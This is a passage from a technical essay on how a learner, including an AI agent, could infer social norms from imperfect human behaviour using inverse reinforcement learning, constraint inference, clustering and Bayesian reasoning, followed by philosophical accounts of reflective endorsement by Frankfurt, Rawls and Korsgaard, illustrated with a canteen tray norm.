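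5. It recalculates the expected paths and repeats the process until another constraint would barely improve the match with the observed paths.

The learner needs the stopping rule because it would otherwise do best by forbidding everything that nobody happened to do. Choosing constraints one at a time isn't guaranteed to find the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen constraints remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

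In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method recovered most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrators heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move anyway. With few demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, it matched the data closely but inferred many false constraints.

In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first estimated what people wanted from walks across the same space without the obstacle, then inferred the obstacle from how the paths changed. The method found the obstacle but also wrongly identified three other squares as obstacles. Comparing behaviour with and without a norm could work the same way, but people follow norms less reliably than they walk around obstacles.

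This difference matters because of step 3. If one walker in a thousand takes the shortcut, the prohibition has a likelihood of zero and the learner discards it, even though the other 999 walkers avoid the shortcut. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

### Learning constraints with a neural network

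Checking every place and action separately soon becomes impractical. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that scores each situation and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two stages. First, an agent learns to collect reward while avoiding what the network currently forbids. Then the learner compares the agent's paths with the demonstrators' and adjusts the network, raising the scores of what the demonstrators do and lowering the scores of what only the agent does. An extra term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible.

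In one test, the agent was supposed to travel around a track and got a reward for each golden tile it drove onto. An agent without constraints stepped back and forth on a single tile, while one with the learned constraints went around the track. In two other tests, simulated robots had to stay out of a region behind their starting point, although moving backwards was easier. The method matched the demonstrators' performance, but so did another method based on imitation learning.

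Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on a four-legged robot to two other robots. One had a different goal, and the other had two disabled legs. Only the new method's constraints let these robots perform as well as an expert. The other methods' constraints prevented all violations but also blocked so much harmless behaviour that the robots did worse than if they had ignored constraints. Transfer is a good test for norms too, because a norm should still hold for a newcomer whose goals differ from those of the people the learner has watched.

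The demonstrators in these experiments obeyed the constraints, so the results don't show how the method handles violators, but the formula gives some indication. It multiplies the exponentiated reward of a path by the network's scores, which is the same as adding the logarithms of the scores to the reward. A score strictly between 0 and 1 therefore acts as a penalty. If 40% of people would take a shortcut without a norm but only 5% take it with one, the best-fitting score is about 0.08, a penalty of 2.54. (The actual training procedure also limits total violations and favours few constraints, so its answer would differ somewhat.) The result would then match pooled IRL's, in which everyone finds the shortcut somewhat unattractive.

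### Allowing for violations

A learner can avoid the zero likelihood in several ways, and the right one depends on why the violations happen.

Some violations are accidents. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that when chance affects outcomes, people can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so hard constraints are inadequate. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended constraint inference to such settings and estimated the demonstrators' risk tolerance along with the constraints. This method would suit a norm against splashing other swimmers, which even careful people sometimes break.

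In other cases, everyone accepts the norm but gives in when the temptation is strong enough. A penalty represents this well. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) extends the method of Scobee and Sastry by replacing prohibitions with penalties proportional to the severity of the violation. Alternatively, a budget lets each person accumulate a limited expected cost over time. Setting the budget to zero makes it a hard constraint.

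When most members of a group never break the norm and a few ignore it, the learner can keep the hard constraint and add a compliance rate so that violations have a likelihood above zero, as in the Bayesian method of Cranefield and colleagues. Neither a penalty nor a budget describes such a group.

More recent work on constraints, including that of Shah and colleagues, often still assumes that demonstrators comply. Even if they comply perfectly, the learner may infer the wrong prohibition. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that learning constraints from safe demonstrations recovers every state from which failure is unavoidable, a larger set than the failures themselves. A careful driver never hits a wall or approaches one too fast to stop, so the learner forbids both. The second prohibition depends on her brakes and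 may not suit another car. Similarly, a learner who watches people avoid a corridor that leads only to a private office might infer a norm against using the corridor, and be wrong once someone adds another exit.

### One shortcut, two explanations

A penalty and a compliance rate may fit the same data perfectly. Suppose 40% of walkers would take a path across a lawn if there were no norm against it, but only 5% do.

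On the first account, every walker has the same penalty for taking the path. The log-odds of taking it are ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 without a norm and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 with one, so the penalty is about 2.54. On the second account, 87.5% of walkers obey the norm strictly and the other 12.5% ignore it. Those who ignore it take the path 40% of the time, so 0.125 × 0.40 = 5% of all walkers take it. If 5 of 100 walkers took the path, that result would be about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely under either account as under the hypothesis of no norm, and equally likely under the two accounts.

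They differ once the path becomes more attractive, for instance because builders have blocked part of the pavement.

| Would take the path without a norm | Do take it, if everyone carries the penalty | Do take it, if 87.5% obey strictly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 41.5% | 11.3% |

If the path's appeal rises to 60%, the difference is small, and the learner typically has to watch about 400 walkers before the evidence favours the right account by 10 to 1. If the appeal rises to 90%, about ten walkers are enough. A learner who can't wait for builders should therefore look for occasions when people were most tempted, such as a downpour or the last minute before a train.

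Recognising individual walkers also helps tell the two accounts apart. The chance that a given walker takes the path on two separate occasions is 0.05², or 0.25%, on the first account and 0.125 × 0.40², or 2%, on the second. One repeat offender therefore favours the second account by 8 to 1. This assumes that walkers don't differ in how much they like shortcuts, since a personal taste for them would also produce repeat offenders.

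The truth may lie between the two accounts. If half the walkers obeyed strictly and the rest had a penalty of 1.79, 5% would take the path now and 10.0% would if its appeal rose to 60%. Distinguishing that 10.0% from the 10.6% expected under the first account would take thousands of observations.

The two accounts also have different implications for a newcomer in a hurry. If everyone weighs the norm's penalty against convenience, other members might well make an exception in the same situation. But if most members never make exceptions, the few people on the lawn are a poor guide to what the group accepts.

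### Separating goals from irrationality

In the shortcut example, the learner knew how attractive the path would be without a norm and how people make choices. A learner that knows neither can infer much less from behaviour, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. For any observed behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

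The choice model, for example, depends only on β multiplied by the values, so reversing the sign of both leaves its predictions unchanged. Someone who keeps off the grass might dislike walking on it and choose well, love walking on it and reliably choose what she likes least, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. Observing her behavior, for however long, can't show which explanation is right.

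Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the learner can't rule out absurd explanations like the second and third just by preferring the simplest one, because some of them are about as simple as any explanation can be. The learner needs assumptions about how people choose, and it can't get those assumptions from the behaviour it is trying to explain.

This ambiguity arises whenever someone breaks a norm. A person who crosses a lawn despite a norm against it may reject the norm, or may accept it but lack self-control. Models of specific biases can help recover what people endorse, but someone has to supply those models.

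### When more demonstrators narrow the possible rewards

A learner that knows exactly how people choose still can't work out a unique reward from one person's behaviour. According to Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observing one demonstrator in a world with S situations leaves S numbers in the reward undetermined. The learner can choose any long-run value for each situation and calculate a reward that explains the behaviour. For example, giving people a larger reward now and a correspondingly smaller one later doesn't change their best choices.

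A second demonstrator can remove this freedom if both have the same reward but live in different surroundings or weigh the future differently. The learner now has 2S unknown values, S for each demonstrator, and both sets must produce the same reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined, up to a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices, exactly when a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2S − 1. Informally, the environments must differ enough that no other reward explains both people's behavior.

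The condition fails if part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does, and then no number of demonstrators is enough. Someone might enjoy sunshine a lot or not at all, but if she can't influence it, her choices needn't reveal which. This gap may not matter much if the learner only has to infer which actions a group accepts, because it concerns things that nobody chooses.

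The result assumes that every demonstrator follows a known model of choice, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It also assumes that all demonstrators have the same reward, which is in doubt in a mixed group. If a complier in one canteen and a violator in another have different attitudes to the norm, a learner that assumes a common reward will try to explain their different behaviour by differences between the canteens.

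### Known irrationality as evidence

Mistakes can be informative if the learner knows what kind they are. Chan and colleagues simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. With enough data, all but one of the biases, at the right strength, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

In one of their examples, the learner watches a driver merge into traffic and has to infer how much she cares about speed, choosing from four possibilities. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing. The learner typically gives the right answer a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will go off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and the learner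 typically gives the right answer a probability of about 50% after watching her.

Norms work similarly. If someone never crosses the lawn, we learn only that the norm outweighs the temptations she has met. But if she crosses it when she is ten minutes late and not when she is two minutes late, we learn roughly how much weight she gives the norm.

These benefits vanish if the learner has the wrong model. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated biased people as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to avoid this, even if the learner misjudged its strength. The researchers could specify the bias exactly in their simulations, but a newcomer to a canteen doesn't have that information.

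Demonstrators who are still learning pose a related problem. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates demonstrators who are discovering how a small grid world works while an algorithm infers their reward. With 25 possible rewards, a guess would give the true one a probability of 4%. An algorithm that assumed the demonstrators' behaviour was settled barely improved on this after 181 demonstrations. Allowing for learning helped even when the assumed learning process was somewhat wrong in its details. Early demonstrations were the most misleading, which is a reason to give little weight to what new members do in their first week and more to how they respond to correction. If a newcomer leaves a tray once, gets a disapproving look, and returns it every time afterwards, the sequence is more informative than either act alone.

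### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Most of these methods choose one reward that makes the data probable. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep a set of rewards instead. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the learner keeps every reward under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set can narrow towards the right answer even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and the declared limits are true.

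The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator contributed 100 journeys. In one condition, each successive demonstrator knew more portals, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew a single portal and ignored the rest. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. Lower figures are better.

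| Condition | Method | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL gained almost nothing from 19 more demonstrators who each knew one portal, because 19 out of 20 ignored any given portal and the method fits average behavior. The same pattern appeared in a test with a small language model, where five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool and misused the other four. The model trained with the reward-set method preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy, worse than chance.

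This is encouraging for groups in which nobody keeps every norm, since some members may keep the norms that others break. But the demonstrators in these experiments erred through ignorance, and in different situations from one another. People who break a norm often do so in the same situations, because the same thing tempts them all.

A bigger difficulty is that the learner's conclusion can depend on the declared limits, through which someone tells it which demonstrators to trust. Suppose the lawn involves a single choice, and r is the value of crossing it compared with going round, between −1 and 1. One walker never crosses and another crosses 40% of the time. If both may fall short by at most 0.1, the first walker's behaviour rules out any r above 0.1, and the second's rules out any r below −0.25, so the learner can't tell whether crossing is good or bad. If the limits are instead 0.01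 for the first walker and 0.4 for the second, r must lie between −1 and 0.01, and the learner concludes that crossing is almost certainly bad.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues propose choosing the reward in the set that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline known to be worse. With equal limits and a baseline of walkers who have no norm, this gives r = −0.25, so the learner infers that crossing is bad. But the method assumes that people without the norm behave worse, which a newcomer would normally need to find out. They note that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually.

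### Skill is not compliance

Another response to uneven demonstrators is to estimate how skilled each one is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues cite work by Mark Beliaev and others that estimates demonstrators' expertise in this way. In the choice model, it amounts to giving each demonstrator k a separate consistency β. The slope that determines the reward weights then becomes

Σ βₖ × (observed features of k − expected features of k)

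so that consistent demonstrators pull harder on the answer. The portal experiment doesn't test this idea, because its maximum-entropy learner gave everyone the same β.

Weighting demonstrators by skill makes sense if they share an aim and some are clumsy, because a clumsy driver's wobbles are no evidence that she likes wobbling. But a skilled driver may speed while a hesitant one keeps to the limit. Suppose eight walkers keep off the lawn but often get lost (β = 0.5), while two know the area perfectly and always cut across it (β = 3). Weighting each walker by β gives the two violators 6 of the 10 units of weight, though they are only a fifth of the group.

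The canteen example shows how a learner can mistake consistency for correctness. If the learner assumes that all diners want the same thing but some are better at doing it, it can read the data in two ways. Either the frequent diners are experts at returning trays and the occasional diners choose at random, or the occasional diners are experts at leaving trays and the frequent diners choose at random. At the best-fitting values of β, the 100 meals favour the first reading by about 2 × 10⁸ to 1, which agrees with what nine of the 12 regulars say. But if every diner had done the opposite with each tray, the learner would have concluded with the same confidence that the experts leave their trays. Its conclusion depends on the frequent diners' steadier habits and larger number of meals, neither of which makes them right about the norm.

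A better model gives each member a skill level and a separate compliance rate. The learner can estimate skill from tasks that the norm doesn't affect, such as walking across town by a route with no lawn in the way. If a walker who never gets lost elsewhere keeps taking the long way round the grass, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and a norm becomes more plausible. If the same walker keeps cutting across the grass instead, she is probably doing so on purpose.

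## One norm with violators, several groups' norms, or a changing norm

A canteen where diners return 64 of 100 trays may have one norm that some of them break. It may instead have two groups of diners, only one of which has the norm, or the norm may have ended halfway through the record. The canteen's totals even fit a norm that was abolished overnight and that nobody violated. Suppose each frequent diner ate 14 meals before the change and one after it, while each occasional diner ate one before and four after. If everyone returned every tray until the change and none afterwards, the newcomer would still count 64 trays returned and 36 left.

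The totals can't separate these explanations, but other details can.

| Evidence | One norm, some violators | Separate norms | A norm that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person over time | Lapses, mostly under temptation | Steady habits | One lasting switch |
| Rebukes | Even some violators rebuke others | Only those who have the norm rebuke others | Rebukes stop |
| Role and setting | One standard throughout | Standard differs by circle or place | Standard lapses everywhere |
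| Order of the meals | No trend | No trend | Early and late meals differ |

These are tendencies, and one sign is rarely enough.

### Sorting people into clusters

Seeing the same people repeatedly matters most for finding groups. If 100 strangers ate one meal each, a 60:40 mixture of people who return their trays 93% and 20% of the time would look exactly like a single group that returns them 64% of the time.

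With repeated observations, the learner can fit a *mixture model*, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several clusters, each with its own reward. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) combines this idea with IRL. Because the cluster memberships are unknown, the method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the memberships and the rewards.

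1. Start with a random reward for each cluster and a guess at each cluster's share of the data.
2. For each recorded path, calculate the probability that it came from each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's share times the likelihood of the path under its reward.
3. Re-estimate each cluster's reward by IRL, weighting every path by its probability of belonging there, and update the shares.
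4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the canteen, return rates can stand in for rewards. Suppose the learner starts with two equally large clusters that return 60% and 40% of trays. A frequent diner who returned 14 trays and left one then has a 99.5% chance of belonging to the 60% cluster, and an occasional diner has a 23% chance. Re-estimating the rates using these probabilities as weights gives 84% and 21%. A second round gives 93% and 20%, and the clusters match the frequent and occasional diners almost perfectly.

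Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles and another ignored them, and the learner received 12 unlabelled paths. It could use up to five clusters but found only two distinct ways of behaving, and the other three clusters were copies. It also assigned one ambiguous path a 30% chance of coming from the expert who avoided puddles. This uncertainty is appropriate because someone who doesn't care about puddles may miss them by luck.

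In the second test, one person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions but not minding going off the road. The learner then had to learn the style of a new drive. Using the clusters worked better than either learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives.

### When the number of groups is unknown

EM needs a maximum number of clusters, which a newcomer can't look up. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of clusters grow with the data. Before the learner sees a person's behaviour, the probability that the person joins an existing cluster is proportional to its size, and the probability that they start a new one is proportional to a constant α. With α = 1, a thirteenth diner would have a 31% chance of joining the four frequent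 diners, a 62% chance of joining the eight occasional ones and an 8% chance of starting a new cluster. The learner then updates these probabilities using the diner's behaviour.

Choi and Kim simulated highway driving in three styles and measured how far the best behaviour under the learned reward fell short of the true optimum. The average shortfall was about 0.35 for their method. For EM it was 0.89 when allowed up to six clusters and 4.53 when allowed only three, the correct number. EM often settles on a poor solution near its starting point, and spare clusters seem to help it avoid this. Learning from each drive separately, without clustering, gave 0.52, which was better than EM in either case.

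Choi and Kim also used 12 games of *Mario Bros* by four players with different tastes. Their method grouped a coin collector's game with the expert player's games, and it split another player's three games between two clusters. They count only the first as an error, but the second would also matter when inferring norms, because a learner might attribute two standards to one person. The method also assumes that the reward stays the same within each recorded path, so it can't represent someone who changes her mind partway through.

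### A shared goal and personal strategies

Clusters with entirely separate rewards leave no place for what the groups have in common. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split each reward in two:

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × reward peculiar to strategy i

The learner penalises large strategy rewards, so whatever the strategies have in common tends to end up in the shared term. In a simulation with 20 ways of balancing a pendulum, the shared term correlated at 0.998 with the true task reward, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed a single reward. For a hopping robot, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.89. A real robot arm learned three table-tennis strokes from human demonstrations and hit 83% of the balls after half an hour of training on each stroke.

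Reading the shared term as the norm and the rest as personal taste may not work when some members break the norm. Chen and colleagues told the learner which strategy each demonstration used, and they assumed that everybody put the task before their personal style, whereas a norm-breaker puts personal style first.

The shared term can also depend on whether the learner gives equal weight to each group or to each diner. In the choice model with β = 1, the frequent diners value returning a tray at ln 14, or 2.64, and the occasional diners at ln 0.25, or −1.39. If the learner minimizes the sum of the squared personal terms, the shared value is the average, which is 0.63 in favour of returning trays when groups are weighted equally and almost exactly zero when diners are.

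### Two return rates in the canteen

If all diners have the same return rate of 64%, the log-likelihood of the canteen's 100 meals is 64 ln 0.64 + 36 ln 0.36, or about −65.3. With separate rates of 93% for frequent diners and 20% for occasional ones, it is about −34.7, so the data are 2 × 10¹³ times as probable as under a single rate.

This comparison unfairly favors the two-rate explanation, because the learner has two numbers to adjust instead of one and may have chosen the groups after seeing who returned their trays. To allow for the extra number, the learner can average the likelihood over all possible rates, as with the compliance rate. To allow for unknown membership, it can give equal prior probability to all 2,047 ways of dividing 12 people into two groups.

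| Account | Log-likelihood at best fit | Log of the average likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for everyone | −65.3 | −67.5 |
| Two rates, groups known in advance | −34.7 | −39.1 |
| Two rates, groups unknown | −34.7 | −46.7 |
| A separate rate for each diner | −34.7 | −49.1 |

Even when the groups are unknown, the data favor two rates over one by about 10⁹ to 1, but over twelve personal rates by only about 11 to 1. So the diners certainly differ, but the evidence that they fall into two groups is modest. That evidence becomes much stronger if the newcomer sorted them by how often they eat before looking at any trays, because the second row then applies.

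Even two clear clusters of behaviour wouldn't establish that there are two norms. The occasional diners may have no norm, or they may ignore a norm that they share, and observing more trays can't show which is true.

According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for inferring several intentions can't handle large, continuous descriptions of a situation. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents a method that can. It first groups similar movements, then estimates a reward for each group. The number of groups doesn't have to be known in advance, and the method sorted the demonstrations perfectly in three of five simulated robot tasks.

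In a fourth task, a robot arm pursued six goals, and the method found 12 clusters because it separated movements with the elbow up from those with the elbow down. Mone and colleagues count this as a strength, since it reveals strategies that the designers hadn't labelled. But a learner that treated each cluster as a separate goal would have counted six too many. Combining the rewards for the two elbow positions brought the estimate closer to the true reward.

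### Who rebukes whom

If occasional diners scold one another when no frequent diner is present, they probably have the norm themselves. This would be the most telling evidence, since a frequent diner who scolds an occasional one shows only that the frequent diner thinks the norm applies to both of them.

Suppose they leave 20 trays at such meals and, as before, a violation draws a justified rebuke with probability 0.25, while unjustified rebukes occur with probability 0.01. Three rebukes and 17 silences then favour a shared norm by about 130 to 1, if the rebukes come independently from different people. Twenty silences count against it by about 300 to 1.

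But people who break a norm may feel awkward about enforcing it. If they rebuke only 5% of violations, three rebukes still favour the shared norm by about 90 to 1, while 20 violations met with silence count against it by less than 3 to 1. So rebukes would be nearly conclusive, but silence might mean only that the occasional diners are embarrassed.

Who is rebuked is also informative. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a particular item, such as a ribbon. Participants saw four members of one group who wore it, each labelled as breaking a rule, and judged whether the rule also applied to the other group.

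The answer should depend on the size of the group. If 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons and all 35 are breaking the rule, four offenders picked at random will all be Glerks only about once in 1,500 times. A rule for Glerks alone would explain four Glerk offenders much better. If 28 of the 35 ribbon wearers are Glerks, all four will be Glerks 39% of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence of a rule for Glerks alone.

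Participants' judgements moved in this direction. They extended the rule to the other group in 28% of judgements when the offenders' group made up 20% of the island, and in 48% when it made up 80%. Children aged 7 and 8 also used this evidence, but those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone. Both adults and children inferred inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian learner would. That bias would help a newcomer to a canteen if it had one norm, but mislead them if it had two.

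The same reasoning helps little with the nine rebukes. Occasional diners left 32 of the 36 abandoned trays, so even if they received all nine rebukes, the evidence that the norm binds only occasional diners would be about 3 to 1.

### Norms that depend on the setting

A group can also look divided because its norms differ from place to place. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, asked 100 people which actions are required, allowed or forbidden in pictured scenes such as a library and a boardroom. Of the actions they most often named as required in a scene, 95% were unique to that scene. A learner that pooled observations across scenes would lose nearly all of these differences.

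Sarathy and colleagues give each norm a context and an interval from Dempster–Shafer theory. The lower end is the support for the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. An interval of [0.9, 1] for "be quiet in the library" means strong support. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could mean either complete ignorance or a large body of evenly balanced evidence.

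With each observation, the learner moves both ends of the interval:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value given the new observation, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

As a simplified case, suppose p₂ = 0.1 and every observation is clearly for or against the norm. One observation in favour narrows the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and one against then narrows it to [0.09, 0.9]. After 20 observations the interval is 0.12 wide, however much they conflict. A narrow interval around 0.6 therefore indicates that the group has been observed many times and its members are divided.

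To test the method, they simulated two agents that moved from a library into a boardroom and learned from 360 people's judgements about what each room permits. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the doorway. Only 42% of people thought that talking was permissible in the library. The first agent's interval was [0.27, 0.64], which includes that figure. The second agent counted some boardroom evidence towards the library, which made it more certain but wrong, with a narrower interval of [0.57, 0.78].

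The test used stated judgements, so it doesn't show how well the method handles violators. The method counts an observed action as endorsement, so it would treat somebody chatting loudly in the library as endorsing loud chatting there. The learner can give unreliable sources less weight, but only if it can identify them.

### How fast to forget

*Reading the Room* stresses that norms change substantially over time, so an agent can't rely on what it learned in training and has to notice what the community currently sanctions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* asks whether an agent can keep up with these changes without starting again, and lists continuous monitoring and Bayesian updating among the approaches.

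With fixed weights, the update rule of Sarathy and colleagues already discounts old evidence gradually, because each new observation multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by p₁. Choosing how fast to discount it is difficult. Suppose a learner keeps a running return rate this way and concludes that the tray norm has ended when the rate drops below 50%. The rate is 90% while the norm holds, and diners return 20% of their trays after it ends.

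| Weight on the newest meal | Abandoned trays in a row that end belief in a living norm | Typical meals needed to notice a dead norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 4 |
| 5% | 12 | 17 |
| 1% | 59 | 85 |

A learner that forgets old observations quickly will mistake three people carelessly leaving their trays behind for a new norm, while one that forgets slowly will keep returning trays, and perhaps scolding others, for weeks after everyone else has stopped.

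A change in who is present can mislead the learner at either speed. If the four frequent diners go on holiday, the return rate drops to 20% although nobody has changed their habits. The learner should therefore track individuals and check whether the same people now behave differently.

A learner can also treat a change in the norm as a hypothesis, instead of discounting old observations at a fixed rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance at each meal that the norm ends. After a long run of returned trays, three abandoned trays in a row raise the probability that it has ended to about 60%, and a fourth raises it to 92%. If the fourth diner returns the tray instead, the probability falls to 25%. This learner responds quickly to a possible change and recovers quickly from a false alarm. It still has to count a party of three as roughly one observation.

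Language models in *NormGym* had the opposite problem to forgetting too quickly. Their stated beliefs about a norm settled early and then hardly improved, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

Individuals also switch aims for their own reasons. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network with a memory to estimate which aim someone is pursuing at each step. In one simulation, a traveller became more likely to abandon its goal with every barrier it met, and the network's estimate tracked this growing frustration. On records of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth, the model found three aims (seeking water, going home and exploring) and predicted unseen behaviour better than an earlier method with a short, fixed memory. A diner who stops returning trays after finding the rack full five times may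 likewise have become frustrated without changing her view of the norm.

Incentives can also cause a switch. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* gives the example of a driver who leaves the highway when a toll comes into effect. To tell such cases from a norm's disappearance, the newcomer can check how people react to violations. Suppose eight of the canteen's nine rebukes followed the first 18 abandoned trays and only one followed the last 18. If the risk of a rebuke had stayed the same, a decline at least that steep would happen less than 1% of the time. A full rack might explain why diners leave more trays, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the others stop minding, unless they had also noticed that the rack was full.

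## Reflective endorsement: what members would uphold on consideration

Nine of the canteen's 12 regulars say that diners should return their trays, but only four usually do. A learner can treat those statements as evidence, alongside the trays and the rebukes. *Reflective endorsement* gives them a bigger role. On this view, a newcomer should follow the norm that members would support after considering the relevant facts and one another's reasons, regardless of what they do at lunch.

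Reflective endorsement suits groups whose members often break their own norms, because abandoning a tray no longer counts as endorsing the practice. But most diners have never thought hard about trays, so the newcomer has to predict what they would conclude if they did. That requires some account of what reflection is.

### Desires about desires

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a desire to do something from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain desire. In one of his examples, described in lecture notes from Pomona College, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. If he wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

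Frankfurt then compares addicts who all take the drug. An unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but his desire for the drug is stronger. A "wanton" addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. A willing addict is delighted with his condition. Three diners who leave their trays could differ in the same way. Only the diner who wishes she were the sort of person who returned her tray endorses the standard she breaks.

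The notes raise the question of why anyone should stop at second-order desires. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles address a related question, which is which higher-order desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly. A diner may wish she were tidier and also wish she cared less about what her colleagues think, and the newcomer can't tell from these wishes alone which one she identifies with.

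A second-order volition concerns a person's own will, so it doesn't by itself show support for a norm. Someone can want his desire to run every morning to prevail over his other desires without thinking that anyone else ought to run. A diner's endorsement counts as support for a norm only if it covers what she and the others may expect of one another.

### Judgements made under good conditions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) compares the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to state the rules it follows. If norms are similar, the newcomer will learn more by asking diners about specific cases (a full rack, a guest's tray, a diner on crutches) than by asking them to state the norm.

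Rawls sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest *considered judgements*. In the canteen, at least five of the eight occasional diners say that people should return their trays, although they would then have to make a walk they usually avoid. Their statements meet Rawls's standard better than those of the frequent diners, who return their trays anyway and would benefit if others did. An occasional diner who denies the norm also stands to gain from the answer.

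But a strict filter would leave the newcomer with nobody to ask, since everyone who eats in the canteen has some stake in the trays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive alternative that starts with all of a person's opinions. In a group of 12, it seems better to keep every statement and give less weight to the self-serving ones.

Reflection starts with considered judgements, but it can change them. A diner might judge that people should return their trays and also accept the principle that customers needn't do work the canteen pays someone to do. When she notices the conflict, she can revise either one. Rawls uses the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state she reaches after weighing various principles and either adjusting her judgements or keeping them.

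Rawls gives two readings of reflective equilibrium. A member might consider only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, which smooths out irregularities and leaves her view mostly as it was. Or she might consider every possible principle, along with all the philosophical arguments, and reach a radically different view. Rawls says moral philosophy needs the second reading, though he doubts that anyone can complete the process. The first is more useful to a newcomer trying to identify a norm already in force, because it stays close to what the member thinks now.

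Rawls does not say how to combine the reflective equilibria of 12 people. He writes that, for the purposes of his book, "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count".

### Why reflection should outrank conduct

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives a reason to favor what people conclude on reflection over what they do. Humans can ask whether their desires are really reasons to act, and on her account a reason is a consideration that survives this scrutiny. She borrows Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority. Reflection often lacks the power to determine what we do, but when we reflect we can't help thinking that we ought to follow our conclusion, and we punish ourselves with guilt and regret when we don't.

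So we should expect a gap between what members endorse and what they do, and we can see signs of it. If a diner leaves her tray but apologises to the cleaner on the way out, the newcomer can infer that she probably thinks diners should clear their trays, which the newcomer couldn't learn from the tray alone.

In her discussion of Hume, Korsgaard warns that people who endorse a general disposition may not endorse every exercise of it. She imagines a lawyer who disapproves of injustice because it usually does harm. The lawyer then finds an opportunity for an unjust act so isolated and secret that it would be useful in every way, and on reflection her disapproval no longer seems a reason to refrain. Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that reflection must test each particular motive. All 12 diners might support returning trays and still excuse someone whose train leaves in four minutes, and a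 newcomer who asked only about the general rule would miss that exception.

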